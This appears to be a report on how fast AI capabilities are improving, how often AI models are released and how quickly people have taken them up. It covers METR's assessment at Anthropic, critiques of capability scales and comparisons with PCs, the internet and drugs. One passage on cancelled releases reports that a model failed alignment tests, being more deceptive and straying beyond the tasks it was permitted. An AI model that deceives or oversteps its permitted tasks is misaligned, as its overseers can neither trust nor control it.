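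They applied this test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier designs, best predicted the other three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier designs. But other accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the data did not show whether progress had moved to a faster steady pace or was still speeding up.

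A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Companies have not focused their training on the test's unusual conditions, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change with confidence.

Progress has accelerated mainly on measures of mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. METR's November results on judgment are consistent with this.

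### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these measurements use models that companies have released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used unpublished data from inside Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up AI development. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October, with an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay for the work but let METR use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

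Their main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when the evaluators included models from all developers. They suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent speed-up comes from underestimating its earlier models.

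It also matters whether Anthropic's models jumped once or are now improving at a faster rate, because a single jump is weak evidence about future growth. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew the graph, found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well.

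METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. For better algorithms to double the pace by themselves, they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding them, in turn, takes both labour and computing power for experiments:

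rate of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiments)

With experiments held constant, labour has to grow with the square of the rate of progress, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, the same speed-up would take only about three to five times as much labour.

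Outsiders cannot check most of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. Even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published case for a doubling therefore relies largely on AECI, where the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

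### Whether AI capability has a unit

A figure such as 1.9 is meaningful only if every point on the index stands for the same amount of ability. The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability has this property. Temperature in Celsius does, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. Without equal steps, test results can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Growth that looks "exponential" or "accelerating" may then reflect how the scale was built instead of how ability changed.

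Lewis showed that a model's time horizon is close to an exponential function of the share of METR's tasks that it completes, with each extra six percentage points roughly doubling the horizon. Models' results over time therefore rise sharply when plotted as horizons in hours, but form a nearly straight line, which becomes steeper in 2024, when plotted as the percentage of tasks completed.

He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because of how the time people need rises with difficulty. If each step up in difficulty doubles that time, a model that gains one step a year will double its horizon every year, even though its ability is growing steadily. Treating hours as a measure of ability also leads to odd conclusions. On the estimates Lewis used, the horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to hours, this one update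 would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

The ECI's logistic formula determines the size of its steps, and a different S-shaped formula could fit the same scores but space the models differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem and is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning have appeared since 2024, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests. They also suit reasoning models, which appeared at about the same time. The index's growth could therefore have sped up even if growth in the underlying ability had not.

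METR's measure also combines different sets of tasks, because the shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the longer ones. The same distortion may therefore affect both time horizons and the ECI, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML is a single test that doesn't combine sets in this way, and it showed no acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the same facts fit the simpler explanation that reasoning models improved faster at what companies trained them to do. The new tests that arrived in 2024 also cannot easily explain the later speed-up at Anthropic, because almost all of the period before that speed-up came after the tests arrived. Newer benchmarks could have had a similar effect since then, though, and the published evidence doesn't rule that out. His argument casts more doubt on exact multiples, such as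 1.4 or 1.9, than on the claim that models are improving quickly.

### Rankings, dates and prices

Some findings, such as rankings, do not need a scale with equal steps, because stretching the scale does not change them as long as the scores stay in the same order. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on time horizons and on the ECI, whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or points. Close rankings are less certain because they depend on the mix of tests. A model that is unusually good at coding will move up if an index adds more coding benchmarks.

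The dates on which models first completed tasks can show progress without a scale of ability. The best models could solve about one in twenty of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in July 2025 and nearly all in September 2026. Dates can also be used to measure the gap between models in months, much as Comin and Mestieri measured the gap between countries in years. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 on the ECI in December 2024, and the first open-weight model to score higher was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in July 2025. We can measure this lag of about seven months without knowing how much ability a point on the index represents, although the two models' margins of error overlap.

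Prices are a useful measure for a similar reason. The cost of reaching a given score is always in dollars, so it can be compared over time, although how fast it falls depends on the score.

Engineers can measure many older technologies directly, using quantities such as a lamp's light output, a train's speed or the number of transistors on a chip. A lamp that gives 1,600 lumens produces twice as much light as one that gives 800. Doubling one of these quantities doesn't always make the technology twice as useful. A room with twice the light doesn't look twice as bright, and few programs run exactly twice as fast on a chip with twice the transistors. But engineers can agree on the quantity itself, so they can say how quickly it grew.

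Temperature once lacked such a scale too. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could give the same reading at the freezing and boiling points of water but different readings in between. In 1848, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. Lewis hopes that AI research will find an equivalent but expects it to be harder, partly because people disagree much more about which of two AI models is more capable than about which of two objects is hotter.

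## Time between AI model releases and between product generations elsewhere

Between March 2023 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 39 models that each became its company's top model, typically about four weeks apart. Each company typically took between 11 and 24 weeks to replace its own top model. Toyota takes about five years between generations of the Corolla, and Boeing has taken 14 to 19 years between generations of the 737. The difference is much smaller if point releases such as GPT-5.1 count as revisions rather than new generations. Whole-number generations, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6, now arrive about once a year, as new iPhones do.

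### Release dates since GPT-4

The table lists each newly named top model from the three companies, with the date outside developers could first use it, even as a preview. It leaves out cheaper and specialised models, updates that kept the same name, and models that only selected customers could use. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Google's release notes and Epoch AI's data. The dates for the newest Claude models are one year before the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, because the company sets those one year after launch.

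| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14) | Claude (Mar 14) | PaLM 2 (May 10) |
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 13) |
| Early 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 29), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9) |
| Late 2024 | o1 (Sep 12) | None | None |
| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude Opus 4 (May 22) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) |
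| Late 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Claude Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28), Claude Fable 5 (Jun 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) |
| Late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13), Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov 10) |

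The median gap between model releases was 84 days at OpenAI, 75 at Anthropic and 168 at Google. OpenAI's gaps have become shorter. GPT-4 Turbo came almost eight months after GPT-4, and GPT-4o came six months after that, but the longest gap since GPT-5 has been 14 weeks.

Google's median is the least certain because it is based on only eight gaps, ranging from four weeks to ten months. It also depends heavily on what counts as a top model. In the eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, Google released four models in its cheaper Flash line. If every new Flash model since 2024 also counts, the median falls to 52 days.

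### How long a model stays the best

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A leading model therefore tends to lose first place to a rival before its own developer replaces it.

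Some of these changes may not reflect a real difference in ability. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in June 2026. Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new results, so an old model's score can change without the model being retested. Both models' confidence intervals also span more than ten points, so a gap of 0.3 is too small to show which model is better.

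### How long models remain available

Developers usually keep selling a model after they release its successor, then withdraw it on a published date. The table gives the time from launch to withdrawal for some of the models above.

| Model | Launch | Withdrawal | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
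| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first stable version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stable version | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 32 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
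| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |

Anthropic's early models lasted about two years, while its recent ones have lasted little more than one. The company says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models but may give only two weeks for previews. It announced the end of GPT-4.5, a preview, less than seven weeks after releasing it.

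Gemini 4 Argon will have been available for nine weeks, the shortest life in the table. Google called it "our most capable model" on October 13. On December 1, the company announced that it would send all requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Retiring an online AI model affects users sooner than ending production of a machine. Boeing delivered its last 747 in January 2023, more than fifty years after the first, and airlines kept flying the ones they had. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail from that day. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it.

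### Changes under an unchanged name

A model can also change without getting a new name. Developers give each fixed version, or snapshot, its own label, often with a date. A customer who requests a dated snapshot gets the same version until the developer retires it, but a name without a date may point to a newer one. For example, OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT currently offers, and the company updated it in June, August and October 2026.

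Google sometimes redirects requests for an old model to its successor. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and eight weeks later it began answering requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch to programmers, but people using an app built on the older model may not have known.

A product can behave differently even if the model stays the same. Companies give a model system instructions, which it receives before the user's message, and tools such as web search. New instructions can make the same model more cautious or more talkative, and a new tool can add abilities. Since December 2026, developers have been able to change the instructions and tools partway through a conversation with a Gemini 4 model.

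Faults in the software around a model can also affect its performance. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. Three days after releasing the models, the company advised customers who used images to repeat their tests.

### Aircraft, cars, phones, chips and drugs

Most physical products have much longer cycles. The table compares the time between generations of the same product, using the year each generation first reached customers or, for chips, the year the maker announced it.

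| Product | Generations | Time between generations |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 1968, 1984, 1998, 2017 | 14 to 19 years |
| Volkswagen Golf | Eight from 1974 to 2019 | 6.4 years on average |
| Toyota Corolla | Twelve from 1966 to 2018 | 4.7 years on average |
| Nvidia data-centre chips | 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| Apple iPhone | Every year from 2007 to 2025 | About 1 year |
| AI models, whole numbers only | GPT-5 to GPT-6, for example | About 1 year |
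| AI models, every new top name | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example | 11 to 24 weeks (medians) |

The iPhone's yearly release cycle is the closest to AI's, and the cycle for chips is getting shorter. In 2024, Nvidia announced that it would switch to releasing a new generation of chips every year.

Drugs do not have generations in the same sense, because a company that changes a drug's active molecule has a new drug and must test it again. Chemists first made the cholesterol drug atorvastatin in 1985, and American regulators approved it in 1996. Its active molecule has stayed the same since.

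Drugs also show that the time between releases can be much shorter than development time. A typical drug takes a decade or more to develop, but American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about one a week, because many companies were working on different drugs at once. AI companies also develop several models in parallel, so a gap of 12 weeks does not mean that a model took 12 weeks to make. Combining releases from several companies shortens the gap further, so the four-week gap across all three AI companies is not comparable to the five-year gap for a single car.

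### New generations and revisions

Carmakers often give a model new headlights or a better engine halfway through its life, and the Corolla figure ignores these revisions. If point releases are the AI equivalent, only whole-number releases should count as new generations. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. Claude 5 arrived just over a year after Claude 4, and Gemini 4 came 11 months after Gemini 3. By this count, a new generation of AI arrives about five times as often as a new Corolla. If every top model with a new name counts, OpenAI's models arrive about twenty times as often as new Corollas.

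Some evidence supports treating whole-number versions as generations. Epoch AI found large gains on the leading benchmarks of the time both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But companies choose the names, and some of the largest changes came without a new whole number. The full version of o1 scored 14 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. GPT-4o had scored only 2.5 points higher than GPT-4, which was released 14 months before it.

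Smaller updates vary just as much. Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the same name but scored about four points higher than the previous version. Claude Opus 4.1 got a new name and gained about one point. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the March version, although their margins of error overlap. A point on the index doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement, so these differences are only a rough guide, but they show that neither a model's name nor the time since the last release indicates how much it has changed.

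A company can also divide the same progress into more releases. GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. Between those two, OpenAI released three other models in the table. If it had skipped them, customers would have waited longer for one large improvement, but the rate of progress over the whole period would have been the same.

Frequent releases are common in software. In 2021, Google began releasing a new version of its Chrome browser every four weeks. These updates rarely change what people can do with the browser, but some AI releases only weeks apart have brought substantial new abilities.

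### Delays and cancelled releases

OpenAI's safety requirements held up its top models twice in 2026. On August 7, the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

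OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TechSpot, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of such training on hold. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less than its median gap between releases.

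OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI still released two cheaper models from the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

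GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The release dates cannot confirm or contradict this, because they do not show when the models would otherwise have come out. If GPT-6.1 Astra had appeared in October as planned, it would have followed GPT-6 Astra by four to eight weeks.

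## Adoption of AI compared with electricity, computers, the internet, smartphones and drugs

In August 2026, less than four years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request. Electricity, the telephone and the personal computer each took decades to reach most American homes. Measured from ChatGPT's launch, AI has also spread faster than the internet and the smartphone, though its use at work has only kept pace with the internet's when measured from GPT-2 in 2019. AI's lead also looks smaller when measured by time spent rather than number of users, because workers spent 5.3% of their hours using it.

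### Surveys of AI, computers and the internet

In October 1984, the US Census Bureau asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked Americans almost the same question about generative AI for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The similar wording makes their surveys the best available way to compare the adoption of the two technologies.

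The three economists surveyed 5,014 people aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and 5,329 in November, after a pilot in June. Each person read a short definition of generative AI, with examples such as ChatGPT. A quarter had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. The others said whether they used it for their job, whether they used it outside work, and how many days they had used it in the past week.

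The respondents came from an online panel of volunteers, who may be keener on technology than most people. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population's education, employment and occupations, then compared them with a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by post. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% about half a year later, so there is no sign of a large bias.

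By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their job. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% used a computer at work. Outside work, 34% used generative AI in 2024, compared with 5% who used a computer in 1984. Whether at work or elsewhere, about 40% of working-age adults used generative AI after two years. Internet use had reached about 20% after two years and 60% after seven.

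The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised its estimate of overall generative AI use in late 2024 to 45%. It also describes AI as spreading faster at work than the PC did, while the working paper had described the two as spreading about equally fast.

The comparison may overstate how quickly the PC spread. The 1984 question covered any computer, including terminals connected to a mainframe, which some offices had used for years before IBM released its PC in 1981. Part of that 25% therefore reflects adoption before 1981.

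### The fall in work use in August 2026

Bick and colleagues have repeated the survey regularly, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their job, down from about 45% in the spring.

Chance alone probably does not explain the fall. If n people answer a survey and a share p of them say yes, the standard error of that share is

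√(p(1 - p)/n)

The tracker draws on nine surveys with just over 40,000 respondents, or about 4,500 per survey, of whom roughly 3,300 would be employed. For a share of 43% among employed respondents, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for one survey and 1.2 points for the difference between two. If the true share did not change, two surveys would differ by less than 2.4 points 95% of the time. Weighting the answers widens that margin, perhaps to 3.5 points, but the fall of about 4.5 points is still larger.

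The volunteers who answer can also change from one survey to the next, and August is an unusual month for teachers and anyone on holiday. Comparing the same month in each year avoids the seasonal problem. The St. Louis Fed put work use at 37.4% in August 2025, based on the same series, so it rose by about three percentage points over the year. Overall use rose by about six points, from 54.6% to 60.8%.

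In another tracker, the share of adults using AI every week rose quickly, from 52% in February to 65% in May, according to Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026). The spring figure for use at work may therefore have been a little high and the August figure a little low, with slower underlying growth. Another survey would help settle this, but the tracker that measures use at work has published nothing since August.

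### Counting from ChatGPT or from GPT-2

Bick and colleagues measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. They chose IBM's PC of August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They picked these dates partly by asking ChatGPT about each technology. They acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC's spread look slower.

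Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from the first usable product instead. For PCs this is 1977, and for AI it is February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. They treat IBM's PC and ChatGPT as the "mass standard", a stage each technology reached about four years later.

The table shows the results of applying both methods to the same data on use at work. In 1993, 46% of workers used computers, 42% used the internet in 2001, and 45% used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

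| Counted from | PC | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product (1981, 1995, 2022) | 12 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| First usable product (1977, 1995, 2019) | 16 years | 6 years | 7 years |

AI spread at work faster than the PC whichever of these start dates we use, but whether it spread faster than the internet depends on the date. Counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI spread more than three times as fast as the PC and nearly twice as fast as the internet. Counted from GPT-2's release in 2019, it spread a little over twice as fast as the PC and slightly slower than the internet. The largest gap with the PC comes from counting the PC from 1977 and AI from 2022, which makes AI almost five times as fast. Counting the PC from 1981 and AI from 2019 gives the smallest gap, with AI 1.7 times as fast.

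AI's lead over the PC is smaller if August's figure of 40.5% is used for AI. If computer use rose steadily between the 1989 and 1993 surveys, it reached that level in about 1990 or 1991, a little over nine years after IBM released its PC. AI reached it just under four years after ChatGPT's release.

The share of workers using the internet jumped from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001 and was still 42% in 2003, which suggests that a change in the survey accounted for part of the jump. Even counting from GPT-2, AI was ahead of the internet just over five years after their starting dates, with 33% of workers using AI in mid-2024 compared with 26% using the internet in 2000.

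GPT-2 is a doubtful counterpart to the Apple II. Shops sold the Apple II to the public, whereas GPT-2 was a research model that people needed programming skills to run. A better starting point might be June 2020, when OpenAI began to offer programmers access to GPT-3 as a commercial service. Counting from then, AI took just under six years to reach 45% of workers, about as long as the internet took to reach 42%. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also considers this start date and argues that the two extra years would still leave AI ahead of most technologies. It rejects a much earlier date because language models before 2020 were far less useful than today's.

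### Electricity, telephones and smartphones

Older statistics usually count homes instead of people. According to the Census Bureau's historical series, 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35% in 1920, 68% in 1930 and 94% in 1950. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, so electricity took almost half a century to reach two-thirds of homes. Esposito and Zhang count from 1896, when a power line began to carry electricity from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, which makes the period 14 years shorter.

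The telephone spread even more slowly. The share of households with one fell from 41% in 1930 to 31% in 1933, because many families gave up their telephones during the Depression. It passed 70% in the mid-1950s, nearly eighty years after Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent. Epoch AI estimates from a published graph of household technologies that the telephone took about sixty years to reach 70%.

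Smartphones are a closer match for AI because surveys usually count individual owners. Pew found that 35% of American adults owned one in May 2011, 46% in February 2012 and 56% in May 2013. Smartphones therefore reached half of adults a little over five years after the first iPhone went on sale in June 2007. By March 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Counting smartphones instead from 1994, when IBM sold an earlier one called Simon, would add 13 years.

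The next table compares how long each technology took to reach between 40% and 50% of the group that statisticians counted.

| Technology | Counted from | Share reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell's patent, 1876 | 41% of households, 1930 | 54 |
| Electricity | Pearl Street, 1882 | 40% of homes, 1922 | 40 |
| PC at home | First popular models, 1977 | About 40% of households, 1999 | 22 |
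| Internet at home | Commercial opening, 1995 | About 40% of households, 2000 | 5 |
| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | 46% of adults, 2012 | 5 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 45% of adults aged 18 to 64, late 2024 | 2 |

Whether a figure counts homes or people matters, because one user is enough for a whole household to count. AI's spread looks even faster when measured by household. In June 2025, 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Electricity reached that share of homes in the second half of the 1920s. But a home with electricity used it nearly every day, while a single chatbot question in two months was enough to count as using AI.

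Leaving out people over 64 also makes AI adoption look higher. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 7% of Americans aged 65 or over used a chatbot daily in February 2026, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49.

### New drugs and vaccines

Successful drugs usually take many years to spread. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reached the American market in 1987. National health surveys found that 2% of Americans aged 45 and over, the age group most likely to need statins, took one between 1988 and 1994. The share was 25% between 2005 and 2008, about twenty years after statins went on sale.

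GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, have spread faster recently. The health research group KFF found that 12% of American adults had taken one by May 2024 and 18% by November 2025. Regulators approved the first of these drugs, exenatide, in 2005, Ozempic in 2017, and Wegovy, a version for weight loss, in 2021. Reaching 18% therefore took about twenty, eight or four years, depending on which approval counts as the start.

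COVID-19 vaccines spread much faster than AI. Americans outside clinical trials began getting them in December 2020, and by the end of May 2021 about half of the population had received at least one dose. The government paid for the doses and urged everyone to take them during an emergency. Each person needed only one or two appointments, so taking a dose is more like trying a chatbot once than using it every week.

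Most drugs are useful to only some people. Someone with healthy cholesterol has no use for a statin, so far fewer than 100% of people would take one even if every suitable patient did. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, and they don't need a prescription. But statin patients normally take a tablet every day for years, while many AI users go for days without opening a chatbot. People who try a drug don't always stay on it, either. In KFF's November 2025 poll, 18% of adults had ever taken a GLP-1 drug, and about a third of them had stopped.

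### Users around the world

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch, which Epoch AI cites as evidence of unusually fast adoption. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the popular chart comparing ChatGPT's growth with that of other products misleading, because it includes social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may have grown just as quickly, and Threads lost much of its early momentum. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million users, once it had run out of curious early adopters.

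Part of that slowdown arises because the early estimate was of monthly users, while OpenAI later reported weekly ones. Growth also picked up again. ChatGPT's weekly users about doubled in seven months, from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Growth then slowed to about half over the next thirteen months, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

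The internet reached a billion users about ten years after its commercial opening, smartphones about five years after the first iPhone, and ChatGPT in less than four years. Google's Gemini app also passed a billion monthly users by October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The ChatGPT and Gemini totals overlap because many people use both.

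Use of generative AI varies widely between countries. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of the world's population used it in the second half of 2025. The share was 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own software, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. Its US figure is about half the share found in Bick and colleagues' August 2025 survey, so its estimates are more useful for ranking countries than for comparing AI with older technologies.

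### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that counts of users don't measure how long people use AI or what they do with it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before.

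Data on working hours partly support the objection. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their job, but its use took up only 5.3% of all working hours. If users work as many hours as other workers, they spend about 13% of their time on it, or five hours of a 40-hour week. Use varies widely from person to person. In late 2024, a third of the people who used AI for work had used it on every workday of the previous week, while one in seven had not used it at all that week.

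Hours of use have not risen lately. The St. Louis Fed, using the same surveys, put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025, slightly above the latest figure. During that last year, the best models became able to do much longer tasks. But a worker who gives an AI agent a long task and turns to something else may report only a few minutes of use, so hours may be a worse measure of AI's role than they were in 2024.

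The objection applies to computers too, because the Census Bureau did not measure hours of computer use in 1984. A secretary may have spent most of the day at a word processor, while an engineer may have used a terminal once a week. Records for factory electricity are better because statisticians counted horsepower. Esposito and Zhang note that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened. AI accounted for about a twentieth of working hours seven and a half years after GPT-2. Horsepower and hours are different measures, but by this rough comparison of intensity, AI is not clearly ahead of electricity.

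Polls that count days of use show faster growth. In surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of US adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, 2026, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*). A typical poll had about 2,000 respondents, so chance cannot explain the 11-point rise. In March, a third of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on only one day (Ipsos, 2026).

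The level of daily use is less certain than its growth. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% of U.S. adults used chatbots daily in February, three times the share Epoch AI and Ipsos found a month later. Pew asked people how often they used chatbots, while Epoch AI and Ipsos asked on how many days they had used them in one week. People who say they use chatbots daily may skip several days. Later polls cannot extend the Epoch AI series because the October questionnaire replaced the top answer with "5 or more days", as Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains.

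Surveys of workers disagree in a similar way. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Three months later, a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees found that half used AI at work but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Gallup's sample was far larger, so its lower figure deserves more weight.

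Some of this use replaces human work. In July 2026, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026). Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. These workers use AI for much more than the transcription and occasional questions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

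The evidence partly supports the objection. The share of people who use AI is far larger than the share of work hours spent using it, and the share of hours has barely changed in a year. But near-daily use has risen, so people who tried a chatbot once and stopped probably don't account for most of the growth in users.

### The price of a PC

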